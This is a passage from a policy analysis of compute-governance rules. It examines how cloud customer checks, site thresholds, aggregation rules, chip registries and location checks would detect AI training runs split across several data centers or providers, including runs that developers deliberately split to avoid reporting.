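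The department took comments until April 29, 2024, and no final rule seems to have followed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. The training reports depended on Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked (White House, 2025). The identity checks were based on a separate executive order from January 2021, which a March notice in the Federal Register (2026) still listed among the government's steps against foreign cyberattacks. So the department could probably still require cloud companies to identify foreign customers, but it would need a new legal basis for the reports on training.

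### Customer checks and a shared total

Egan and Heim had proposed a scheme that would cover only customers whose total use passed a set number of FLOP, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4, but would include Americans. Providers would check such a customer's directors, owners and stated purpose, and anyone to whom it sublet the chips. Providers would also set alerts at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off a customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks.

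Providers can calculate the total because they bill by the chip-hour. In the example, each provider bills about 21 million chip-hours. H100s running at full speed for that long could perform 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times what the run used at each provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes such a total as an upper bound on the size of any single job. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, all four providers would get the 50% alert if they counted chips at full speed. They would have a reason to ask what the customer was doing, though none would have to report it.

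A cloud company can add up a customer's use across all its own data centers. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls this relatively straightforward and considers it much harder to track use across several providers. However, it says a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would therefore need more than ten providers to keep each share below it, and few companies can supply compute on that scale.

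This argument works for a run ten times the threshold, but the run in the example is only 20% above it, and two providers would be enough to hide it. The largest run of 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would need only six providers. The smaller each provider's share, the more companies can supply it, so counting only the providers able to host a whole frontier run understates how many a developer could choose from.

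The obvious remedy is for providers to compare records. Egan and Heim suggest a mechanism for this but warn that American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell one another. They recommend that the government publish guidance, and note that it has already said companies may share information about cybersecurity threats. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection could also help, by letting two companies find the customers on both their lists without revealing the others.

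Seferis and Fist describe a scheme in which cloud providers verify their customers and report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using customer identifiers in place of names. For each customer, software then adds up jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran side by side and exchanged a lot of data. It flags the customer for inspection if the total FLOP or the combined speed is too high.

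A regulator can add up the parts only if it knows about them, so each part must be reportable at a much lower threshold than the whole run. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 FLOP for each part when the threshold for the whole run is 10^26. Each part in the example is 30 times the lower threshold, so the central body would receive four reports under one identifier and add them up to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

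But a reporting level of 10^24 FLOP would cover many more customers. About 290 H100s can perform that much computation in 100 days, and many companies that will never train a frontier model rent that many. Egan and Heim expect their own scheme to cost little because so few customers would reach its threshold, unlike the rules against financial crime, which cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Low costs are less certain if the reporting level is 10^24 FLOP.

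Seferis and Fist argue for their method by working through the ways a developer might split a run, but did not test it on real cloud records. They expect the exchange of updates between replicas to remain visible even with low-communication training, and the estimated traffic supports this. Each replica of a model the size of Llama 3 would send about 1.8 petabytes over 900,000 steps, assuming 4-bit numbers and 100 steps between synchronizations. Seferis and Fist accept that the method would fail if replicas could train almost independently. Kryś and colleagues are less confident. They think detection will be difficult unless providers share information, and they find that work on customer checks and monitoring is progressing too slowly.

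### How far the comparison with banks holds

Chip-hours can replace dollars, but somebody has to choose the period over which to count them. Banks add up cash over one business day. Computing has no obvious equivalent, because a training run can last months and a customer may pause or move it. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer will want to finish within 18 months, because a model that takes much longer will be out of date. A running total over 18 months would cover nearly any run worth splitting.

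A threshold on a customer's total compute would also cover much besides large training runs. A customer that steadily uses 5,300 H100s reaches 10^26 FLOP in 18 months, even if it only runs models to answer users' questions. Egan and Heim add that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the training itself, so a developer's total may pass the threshold even when its largest training run is well below it. They expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or far more. In those cases, a high total is a reason to ask the customer questions, but it isn't enough to prove that a training run passed the threshold.

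Training is also hard to tell apart from other work, at least without reading the customer's code. Providers can see how many chips a customer has, how they are connected and how much power they draw. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites software that used such measurements to distinguish jobs involving ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But the jobs came from a research dataset and may not resemble frontier training. An error rate of 5% might also be too high if every false alarm went to a regulator.

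Cloud companies could avoid this problem by reporting customers the way banks report cash. A bank reports $11,000 in cash whatever the money is for, and officials decide whether to look further. A cloud company could likewise report any customer whose compute use exceeds a certain total, and include the customer's own statement of what it used the chips for. The word "could" in the 2024 proposal also suggests this approach. Officials would receive more reports about harmless work, but providers wouldn't have to classify anything.

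Customer data is probably more sensitive in computing than in banking. A sudden order for thousands of chips suggests that a developer is about to train a new model, and some of the largest cloud companies develop competing models. This is a good reason to send reports to a government body, as banks do with their cash reports, and not to other providers. The body would need only an identifier, the number and type of chips, and the hours. It would also have to make sure that a developer's subsidiaries didn't appear as unrelated customers. Adding up chip use by ultimate owner would be safer than copying the presumption that commonly owned companies are separate.

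Cloud companies may also be less independent of their customers than banks are. Microsoft has close financial ties with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both gain from fast progress. It recommends outside scrutiny, along with rewards or protection for whistleblowers. It also recommends treating a cloud company's use of its own chips the same way as a customer's use.

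A government could copy the structuring offense as well, but prosecutors would find purpose even harder to prove than with cash. Few people have an innocent reason to divide $18,000 between two banks on the same day, but a developer may rent from several providers because chips are scarce. It would be simpler to require any developer above a run threshold to list all its providers and the chip-hours it bought from each. Officials could check the list against the providers' bills, and omitting a provider would be a violation whatever the developer's motive.

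## Which multi-site runs a site threshold still catches

A site threshold catches a multi-site run if at least one site is large enough that its owner has to register it. The table compares the main cases using the American order's threshold of 10^20 OP/s, counted in 16-bit arithmetic. The frontier here means the largest run of 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The 10-gigawatt run and the last two rows are hypothetical.

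| Case | Smallest site, relative to the threshold | Speed of the links | Who owns the chips | Size of the run, relative to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's two Fairwater sites | 4.4 times | Dedicated fiber, speed unpublished | Microsoft | No run announced; capacity for 8 times in 100 days |
| 10-gigawatt design study | 2.8 times | 6 million Gbit/s | One developer | 100 times |
| Google's test across four regions | Unpublished | 2 to 5 Gbit/s | Google | Unpublished; a model of 12 billion parameters |
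| INTELLECT-1 | 1/12,600 | 0.5 to 4 Gbit/s | 30 companies and individuals | 1/8,300 |
| Covenant-72B | 1/5,000 | Reportedly 0.1 to 0.5 Gbit/s | At least 70 participants | 1/1,000 |
| One customer of four cloud providers | 1/12 at each provider | About 9 Gbit/s would be enough | Four cloud companies | 1/4 |
| A hidden run on 34 sites | 1/6,300 | 0.1 Gbit/s | One developer | 1/50 |

Rahman modeled the hidden run with sites just small enough to stay off the register in MIRI's draft treaty. The 9 Gbit/s figure for the cloud customer assumes Llama 3's batch size, 100 steps between synchronizations and 4-bit numbers.

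So far, every known model trained on very small sites has been at least a thousand times below the frontier. The cloud customer's run is more worrying because it is a quarter the size of the largest in 2025, yet each provider supplies only a twelfth of the threshold amount of compute.

### The smallest number of sites

Let C be the total capacity a run needs, in OP/s, and T the site threshold. If a developer uses n sites and each has less than T, together they have less than n × T. To escape the threshold, the developer therefore needs

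n > C ÷ T

With fewer sites, at least one of them must reach the threshold.

For a run with 10 gigawatts of power, C depends on how much power each chip needs. Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. That makes about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100:

10 GW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 7.1 million H100s

7.1 million × 9.9 × 10^14 OP/s ≈ 7.1 × 10^21 OP/s

7.1 × 10^21 ÷ 10^20 ≈ 71 sites

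Each site would draw about 140 megawatts. The developer in the design study, with 23 sites, could not have escaped the site threshold. The chips would also be hard to buy unnoticed. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's stock in January at just over twice the amount needed.

By then the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, and the B300, a Blackwell chip, brought in most of it. For an earlier Blackwell model, the GB200, Rahman gives a speed of 1.62 × 10^17 OP/s per rack of 72 chips. At that speed, the design study's 51,000 racks would total 8.3 × 10^21 OP/s, and the developer would need 83 sites of about 120 megawatts each. The study's own figure for rack speed is slightly higher, which gives 92 sites. The newer chips change the answer little because, in 16-bit arithmetic, they need only about 14% less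 power per operation.

A run of 10^25 FLOP is a very different case. To finish in 100 days at 40% utilization, it needs

10^25 FLOP ÷ (8.64 million seconds × 0.4) ≈ 2.9 × 10^18 OP/s

which is 3% of the threshold. The developer can put all 2,900 H100s in one building and register nothing. Splitting the run would gain it nothing, at least as far as this rule is concerned. The same calculation for larger runs shows where splitting starts to matter:

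| Run, completed in 100 days | C ÷ T | Fewest sites that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (European threshold) | 0.03 | 1 |
| 10^26 FLOP (American threshold of 2023) | 0.29 | 1 |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.87 | 1 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest run of 2025) | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 4.3 | 5 |

A developer needs a second site only above about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or above half that if officials count the same chips in 8-bit arithmetic, and even then it can avoid one by training for longer. The 3 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP rows are close to guesses that Nesov made in the discussion under backslashN's post. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, may have taken the smaller amount, and expects the company's next large pre-training run, in January 2027, to take about the larger one. If the first guess is right, the threshold was too high even for single-site training,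 since a company could have trained one of the best models of 2026 in one building below it.

C ÷ T is the minimum number of sites, and slow connections can push the actual number far above it. Under the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s, a two-year run of 10^25 FLOP needs at least 13 sites, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization. The cheapest arrangements in Rahman's model use 16 sites with connections of 1 gigabit per second, 34 at 100 megabits per second and 3,082 at 10 megabits per second. The hardware costs $13 million with the fastest of these connections and $2.8 billion with the slowest. But Rahman doubts that a government could keep connections slow, since fast internet costs almost nothing compared with a site's chips.

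### Ball against Heim and Pilz

Policy writers have argued since 2024 about how much multi-site training matters for compute thresholds. Dean Ball argued that it matters a great deal in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, which he wrote for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047. That earlier bill on advanced AI would have made large data centers check their customers' identities, and the Commerce Department's 2024 cloud proposal had a similar aim. Ball argued that if such a rule covers only customers above a compute threshold, it gives anyone who wants to avoid it "precise instructions for how to do so". The customer can split the run into three or four parts, or possibly millions, and stay below the threshold at every facility.

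Ball was not sure that splitting a run across data centers would ever work. It was unclear whether the data centers could belong to different companies or contain different chips, how far apart they could be, and how many a developer could use. Experiments have since answered most of these questions, though only for runs far below the frontier. Covenant-72B used servers from independent owners, and Google has trained across four regions and mixed two generations of its chips in one run. How many sites a developer can use remains the most uncertain.

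Ball's title claims more than the argument about splitting supports. Dividing a run among four facilities can evade a threshold applied to each facility, but not one applied to the whole run's compute. Ball objects to run thresholds for other reasons, mainly that compute gets cheaper and developers learn to do more with less of it. Those objections have held up, since most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

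Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing power, told Transformer that fears about multi-site training are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own data centers that could supply a frontier run, even counting several sites together. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up, and cloud companies could share records to expose a customer who splits a run among them. Anyone else who tried to build the sites in secret would need scarce chips and a lot of money, and both the sites and the construction of the fiber between them would still be too large to hide.

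Ownership has become more concentrated, which strengthens their case. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The point about fiber has weakened, because low-communication training can run over ordinary connections. Transformer's article itself notes that reinforcement learning might remove the need for both large sites and large fiber projects.

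Heim and Pilz disagree with Ball less than it seems. They would have officials watch owners, purchases and cloud records, none of which is a site threshold. They therefore defend the oversight of computing power in general but don't answer Ball's complaint about counting by facility.

Kryś and colleagues add that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute but does not reduce the amount they need. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because those companies can quickly adopt any method that startups invent. Rahman's results suggest that spreading a run among many small sites increases the compute it needs. A run across 34 sites achieves only as much as a single-cluster run with 37% of the compute, and with 101 sites the figure falls to 26%. These percentages are extrapolated from small experiments, but the direction is hardly in doubt. C in the inequality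 therefore grows as a developer adds sites, so escaping the threshold takes more sites than simple division suggests.

Ball's later work moves away from compute altogether. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies instead of models, for example any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that models now gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning and from thinking longer when answering questions, which a count of training operations reflects poorly. They also find training compute hard to define. If a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, for instance, it is unclear whether the repeated work counts twice. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office, and it is not government policy.

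A spending trigger has the advantage of working the same way however many sites a company uses. But it would miss the first table's hidden run, whose hardware costs about $31 million, and probably every volunteer project so far.

Heim, who had defended run thresholds with Koessler, has since co-authored a study of them for the European Commission's research center (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). That is consistent with calling the fear of splitting overstated, but it means neither side of the dispute now considers the size of individual sites very important.

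### Companies that split a run for power

Whether these arguments hold depends on who is training the model and why the sites are small. A threshold can miss a training run because the developer uses small sites for unrelated reasons or because it chose their size to avoid the rule.

A site threshold still catches most large companies, because they make each site as large as they can. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so these companies' main sites exceed a fixed threshold by a wider margin every year. Ball wrote that the leading companies had little reason to hide the scale of their runs in the market at the time.

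The threshold still misses some runs that no one is trying to hide. If a company trains a model at one registered campus and another that is just too small to register, officials will underestimate the size of the run. A company that trains an efficient model on 29,000 chips also stays under the threshold. Heim and Pilz's short list of owners helps because officials can ask the company what other data centers it has.

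### Cloud customers

The short list is less helpful when the developer rents its chips, as most frontier developers do, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A site threshold would make a cloud company register a very large data center, but the register would identify the owner of the chips rather than the developer using them for a training run. Officials also can't assume that a large site is training a frontier model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the total is probably still under half when the AI labs within Google and Meta are included.

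A site threshold misses a customer that splits a run among four providers, whether it does so because none has enough chips free or to stay below a reporting level, and the providers' records look the same in both cases. Ball's argument is most convincing here, because four parts are enough, that number is within the range of sites that low-communication methods handle well, and the customer doesn't have to build anything. Heim and Pilz's reply depends on cloud companies sharing their records, which no American rule requires. Officials can still use Kryś and colleagues' point that the customer has to pay for all the compute somewhere, so the full amount appears in the four providers' bills even if nobody adds them up.

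### Volunteers

A site threshold misses volunteer pools completely. Their members contribute single servers because that is what they have, and they would do the same if no threshold existed. Heim and Pilz's list of a dozen owners doesn't include them. These projects have stayed small because of the amount of compute they can gather, as Kryś and colleagues' argument would predict.

Startups in this field may not be short of money for much longer, at least for runs below 10^26 FLOP. Kryś and colleagues estimated in July 2025 that these startups had raised about $145 million in venture capital. That is almost five times the hardware cost of Rahman's arrangement for 10^25 FLOP, although that run takes two years. Rahman estimates that the hardware for 10^26 FLOP over the same connections would cost $3.8 billion.

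Epoch AI concludes that volunteer projects limit which models a government can regulate if enforcement relies on large data centers. A reader who replied to Ball on Hyperdimensional was more alarmed, because they saw control over chips as also the most humane way to enforce a rule. If a company refuses safety tests, a government would rather switch off its data center than jail its staff. Switching off volunteers' computers would be much harder. Ball thought the extreme case, frontier training on personal devices, was unlikely, and nothing since has come close to it.

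### Developers who want to stay unseen

This last group is the only one in which a developer that escapes the threshold always means to. Such a developer can use the inequality to work out how many sites it needs, and can respond to a lower threshold by using more. At 10^20 OP/s it can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in one building. It might still prefer ten sites of about 4 megawatts each, since satellites are much less likely to pick those out. The links would need only about 9 Gbit/s on the same assumptions as for the cloud customer, so the developer wouldn't have to dig visible trenches for new fiber. Heim and Pilz claim that the sites would be too large to hide, but they had runs of several gigawatts in mind, and the claim doesn't apply to a run of this size.

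Training runs are even easier to hide when frontier models need less compute. backslashN calls Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such agreement, Plan A, would let developers publish improvements in algorithms on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Nesov replies that the effect on such agreements depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, and estimates that a developer with the newest methods would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0.

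That much compute is hard to buy quietly, even if the sites are inconspicuous. At the prices Rahman uses, 29,000 H100s with their servers and network cost almost $1.5 billion, and spreading them among many small sites means buying more chips. Rahman therefore ranks chip tracking among the most effective countermeasures and considers monitoring internet traffic likely to fail. Heim and Pilz's argument about purchases still holds here, though their argument about visible buildings doesn't. The purchase argument is weaker for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes a few hundred chips if the developer will wait two years.

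## Six aggregation rules tested on one example

A government can fix a site threshold by adding an aggregation rule, which specifies when separate sites count as one. American air-pollution permits use such a rule for neighboring plants in the same industry under common control. For AI training, the rule determines which multi-site runs officials learn about and how many unrelated data centers they register.

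Suppose four sites have 0.4 × 10^20 OP/s each, or about 40,000 H100s, and the threshold is 10^20 OP/s per site. At 40% utilization:

4 × 0.4 × 10^20 OP/s × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^19 useful OP/s

10^26 FLOP ÷ (6.4 × 10^19 OP/s) ≈ 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days

In 100 days the sites could complete a training run of 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly larger than the largest run of 2025. Each site would draw about 57 megawatts.

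The same computing power can belong to different people and serve different purposes:

- Fast fiber: one company owns all four sites, connects them with dedicated fiber and trains one model.
- Slow link: the same company does this over 5 Gbit/s links, with low-communication training.
- Tenant: a developer rents one site from each of four unrelated cloud companies and trains one model.
- Cloud: one cloud company owns all four sites and rents them to many unrelated customers, none of whom trains a large model.
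- Volunteers: about 20,000 people contribute a server with eight H100s each, and nobody coordinates them. This is some 400 times the capacity that the participants in Covenant-72B had at any one time.

In the cloud case there is no large run to find, so a rule that combines the four sites raises a false alarm.

### The rules and their results

| Rule | Wording | What officials must know | Known before training starts? |
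|---|---|---|---|
| No aggregation | An owner reports any data center above 10^20 OP/s. | The capacity of each site | Yes |
| Link speed | Data centers count as one if a link of more than 300 Gbit/s connects them. | The capacity of each site and the speed of every link | Yes |
| Common ownership or control | All data centers that a company and its affiliates own or control count as one. | Who ultimately owns or controls each site | Yes |
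| Joint use | All data centers that help train the same model count as one. | Which sites work on which model | Only if the developer reports its plans |
| Customer total | All the capacity that a customer and its affiliates rent counts as one, whoever provides it. | What each customer rents from every provider | Usually, from contracts |
| Chip registry | The government records who owns each AI chip and adds up every owner's chips. | Every sale and transfer of chips | Yes |

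For each rule except the first, a total above 10^20 OP/s leads to a report. Applied to the five cases, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Fast fiber | Slow link | Tenant | Cloud | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aggregation | Misses | Misses | Misses | No false alarm | Misses |
| Link speed | Catches | Misses | Misses | False alarm if the sites have fast fiber | Misses |
| Common ownership or control | Catches | Catches | Misses | False alarm | Misses |
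| Joint use | Catches | Catches | Catches | No false alarm | Covers the run, but nobody has to report it |
| Customer total | Misses, unless a company's own chips count | Misses, unless a company's own chips count | Catches | No false alarm | Misses |
| Chip registry | Catches | Catches | Misses | False alarm | Misses |

If officials count each site separately, they need the least information, but they miss every run in the example. A lower threshold helps only until developers adjust to it. At 0.3 × 10^20 OP/s, the owners would have to report these four sites, but not six smaller sites with the same total capacity.

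### Why link speed fails

The 2024 US proposal set a limit of 300 Gbit/s, and the earlier executive order set one of 100 Gbit/s. Either limit would cover the company with fast fiber, which exchanges updates at every training step. At Llama 3's batch size of 16 million tokens, ordinary training would need about 16,000 Gbit/s on each link of a ring joining the four sites.

If the company synchronizes every 100 steps and sends 4-bit numbers, the required bandwidth falls to 40 Gbit/s. With batches as large as DeepSeek-V3's and 200 steps between synchronizations, it falls to about 5 Gbit/s. That combination is untested on a run this large, but the company could use a link eight times as fast and still be far below either limit.

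A much lower limit would group data centers that aren't training a model together. Nearly every large data center has an internet connection faster than 5 Gbit/s, and the 2024 proposal counted indirect connections too, so a limit of 5 Gbit/s would put most of the country's data centers in a single cluster. Even at 300 Gbit/s, a cloud company's sites could count as one because of the fiber that carries its customers' files and backups. No limit separates training links from other links, because the link that training needs can be slower than the ones data centers have for other reasons.

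In the tenant case, nobody would have to report even if the links were fast, because each of the four cloud companies possesses only its own site.

Some proposals would cap link speed instead of using it to define a cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one, from a request for comments by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), that would limit communication between chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group. That is 8 Gbit/s for each chip, while the company in the slow-link case needs only 5 Gbit/s for a whole site of 40,000 chips. The cap would make training inside a site harder but would barely affect the exchange between sites.

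*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes bandwidth caps of this kind, enforced by cable inspections and cameras, but says their effectiveness "may rapidly diminish" as distributed training improves. Rahman recommends against bandwidth caps because a government would have to slow household connections far below their current speed to stop small sites from training together. Rahman also expects little from monitoring internet traffic, since nearly all of it is encrypted and training across small sites can use less bandwidth than an average American home connection provides.

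### Why ownership brings in ordinary cloud companies

An ownership rule doesn't depend on the links between sites, so it treats the company with fast fiber and the company with slow links the same way. It can also be applied before training starts, because the company already owns its chips by then.

The rule works poorly for cloud companies because they own chips for other people to use. A company reaches 10^20 OP/s with about 101,000 H100s, which draw about 140 megawatts. It could spread them across ten 14-megawatt sites, each serving hundreds of unrelated customers. The rule would add up all that capacity even though no single customer could use all of it.

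Few companies are involved. The five largest owners held 71% of the world's capacity at the start of 2026 and were on average about 20 times over the threshold. The remaining 29% was enough for at most 43 more owners with 101,000 H100s each, and probably far fewer reached that level, because some owners hold much more than others. The total has grown since then, but a government could still handle this many reports.

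However, a large cloud company is above the threshold every day of the year, whether or not anyone is training a frontier model on its chips, so officials can't tell from its report when a run is happening. If the purpose of the rule is to show who is training a large model, most of the reports are false alarms. But a cloud company belongs on the list if the purpose is to show who could train one, because it could stop renting to small customers and give all four sites to one developer.

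"Control" also needs a careful definition. Amazon runs its New Carlisle campus for Anthropic, and both companies could claim or deny control of it. If long-term exclusive use counts as control, officials would count the same chips twice; otherwise, Anthropic's total would leave out the site. In the tenant case, each cloud company owns 0.4 × 10^20 OP/s, so the rule detects nothing under either definition.

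The United States has tried counting by company, though in export control. In January 2025, BIS published a rule on the spread of AI chips, which Mince (2025) describes in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* as a worldwide licensing requirement. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the rule limited how many AI chips a company could deploy in each country. The number of buildings that held the chips didn't matter.

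Under one exemption, buyers could receive a limited amount of computing power each calendar year without a license. According to the legal news site JD Supra, they had to notify BIS when they reached the yearly maximum, and any shipment above a certain size required advance notice. That size works out to about 200 H100s. The rule shows that officials can write a per-company total into law, but not that they can enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS later announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

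### Why joint use is accurate but known late

Joint use is the only rule that finds the run in the fast-fiber, slow-link and tenant cases without a false alarm in the cloud case. It describes what the regulator is looking for, and MIRI's draft treaty includes a version of it.

The definition of "help train" should include sites that only generate answers for reinforcement learning. Such sites contribute to the same model, even though they never exchange parameter updates with the others. The European Commission's guidelines on counting compute could serve as a template for this definition.

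Joint use is hard to detect in time. The company with slow links and the cloud company can own identical buildings, chips and cables, and nobody can tell them apart by inspecting the hardware before the run, because the joint use has not started. If the developer then had two weeks to report, as in the EU, the four sites could finish more than three-quarters of a 10^26 FLOP run by the deadline.

Technical detection cannot yet fill the gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software that recognizes AI training from power and network measurements becomes less accurate when developers split the training among several cloud providers, and that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their training. Some AI chips have a secure area that could one day be used to prove to an outsider what they have computed, but it doesn't yet work for jobs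 that span many chips, and the run in the example uses 160,000. Tamper-resistant counters that record a chip's operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common.

A regulator can get the information earlier by asking developers for their plans. The 2024 proposal in the Federal Register would have done this through quarterly notices. A notice on April 15, for example, would have covered plans up to October 15. BIS would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours for each of 15 companies.

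Quarterly notices suit large, slow projects better than an 18-day run. A developer that decided on April 16 to train the model could finish it, and four more like it, before the next notice on July 15. The draft treaty avoids this by requiring a report before any run above its lower limit begins. A domestic rule could require both a quarterly forecast and a brief notice before each run.

Developers may object that their training plans are among their most valuable secrets. BIS proposed to treat the answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, the law on which it based the reports. A more serious objection is that a developer with something to hide will not report, and an official who has only the joint-use rule has no other source of information.

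### Adding up what a customer rents

In the tenant case, adding up the customer's rentals across the four providers' billing records reveals the run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an analysis by the research organization RAND in which someone could hide a training run of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. A regulator would miss that run if it checked each job individually, but would catch it by keeping a running total for each customer.

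Each provider has to report its part even though that part is below the threshold, as with the shared total for cloud customers. Officials would normally learn of the total before training starts, because a customer has to reserve 40,000 chips before using them. However, a developer could sign the last contract only days in advance. A customer can also move part of its business to a country that requires no reports.

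Using both customer totals and ownership totals still leaves a gap. If a developer owns two of the four sites and rents the other two, its ownership total and customer total are each 0.8 × 10^20 OP/s, and neither reaches the threshold. To catch this developer, officials must add the chips it owns to those it rents, and subtract any that it rents out to others. Combining owned and rented sites is probably more common than using only one kind, since many AI companies use both.

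### Chip registries

An ownership rule relies on companies to count their own chips. Under a registry, the manufacturer gives each chip an identifier and records the first buyer. Later owners report every transfer and the chip's eventual destruction. The government can then calculate an owner's total without asking the owner.

Such a registry is practical mainly because so few factories make advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts fewer than two dozen in 2023 and says a registry needs more engineering but no new science. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have monitors follow each new chip from manufacturing through testing, packaging and sale to installation in a declared facility. Where monitors could not do this, production would stop.

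In the five cases, a registry gives the same results as an ownership rule. It misses the tenant, because the chips belong to four companies, and it flags the cloud company. Its advantage is that it can expose a false report from an owner. If the company in the slow-link case reported only one site, its purchases of 160,000 chips would contradict the report.

Rahman ranks chip tracking among the best countermeasures but sees a gap in its coverage of older hardware. A developer might combine unregistered older chips with registered new ones and exceed a compute threshold for training runs without the regulator noticing.

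*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats a warning from Sastry and colleagues that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse the registry. It also cites Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control over computing infrastructure. This is a good argument against policing networks, as the failure of link speed shows, but it is weaker against a registry that covers only specialized chips from a handful of factories and exempts owners who have few of them.

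### Location checks

A registry records who owns a chip but can easily lose track of where it is. A location check tests this from a distance. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the time taken. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the time limits how far away the chip can be:

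greatest distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. The true distance is less, because light is slower in fiber and the chip needs time to sign. Officials can narrow down the area by using several servers in different places. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

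This is accurate enough to distinguish countries but not neighboring buildings. Response times from two buildings 300 meters apart differ by about 3 millionths of a second, less than the ordinary variation in network delays. A location check therefore can't count the chips at a site, but it can confirm that registered chips are still roughly where their owner reported them. Rahman points out that if thousands of chips stop responding at once, officials know to ask why.

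The Chip Security Act would put such checks into law by requiring a way to verify where advanced AI chips are, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). As of November 2026, members of Congress were considering it for the annual defense bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

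Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise. He says they responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions but put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on H100s. It also objects to the industry's demand that companies first validate the technology worldwide, because doing so would require deploying it.

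Foster and the campaigners have an interest in the bill, but others support them on this point. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar for its own AI chips in all its data centers. So an honest owner can certainly locate its chips. A check is much less certain to withstand an owner who tampers with the hardware, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists strongly tamper-resistant versions as still needing research.

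Chips already in use are a problem for the same reason. Rahman notes that manufacturers can't add these checks to older chips that lack the right firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful and think retrofitting might take one to two years if a government already tracks the chips.

As it stands, the bill would do little for the four-site example. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version applies to chips exported to a foreign country or moved within one, so it doesn't cover the four sites if they are in the United States. It also lets the Commerce Department choose the method, and the department could settle for periodic audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled visit, and argues that inspectors should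 come at random or at very short notice. The objection is sound whatever the law says, because an owner with four sites could show inspectors the same chips at each one in turn.

The bill would not help with volunteers who use gaming hardware either. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the draft excludes consumer chips. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate any advanced AI chip. If that bill applied inside the United States, the licenses would amount to a registry of who runs which chips.

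### A combined rule

Ownership totals are available early but say nothing about use, while joint use is the right thing to measure but invisible in advance. A government could ask for each from the party that knows it:

- An owner whose AI chips exceed 10^19 OP/s in total, including those of its affiliates, reports the total and the location and capacity of each site above 10^19 OP/s.
- A developer that plans a run above 10^26 FLOP reports, before it starts, every site it will use, owned or rented, and the expected number of operations at each.

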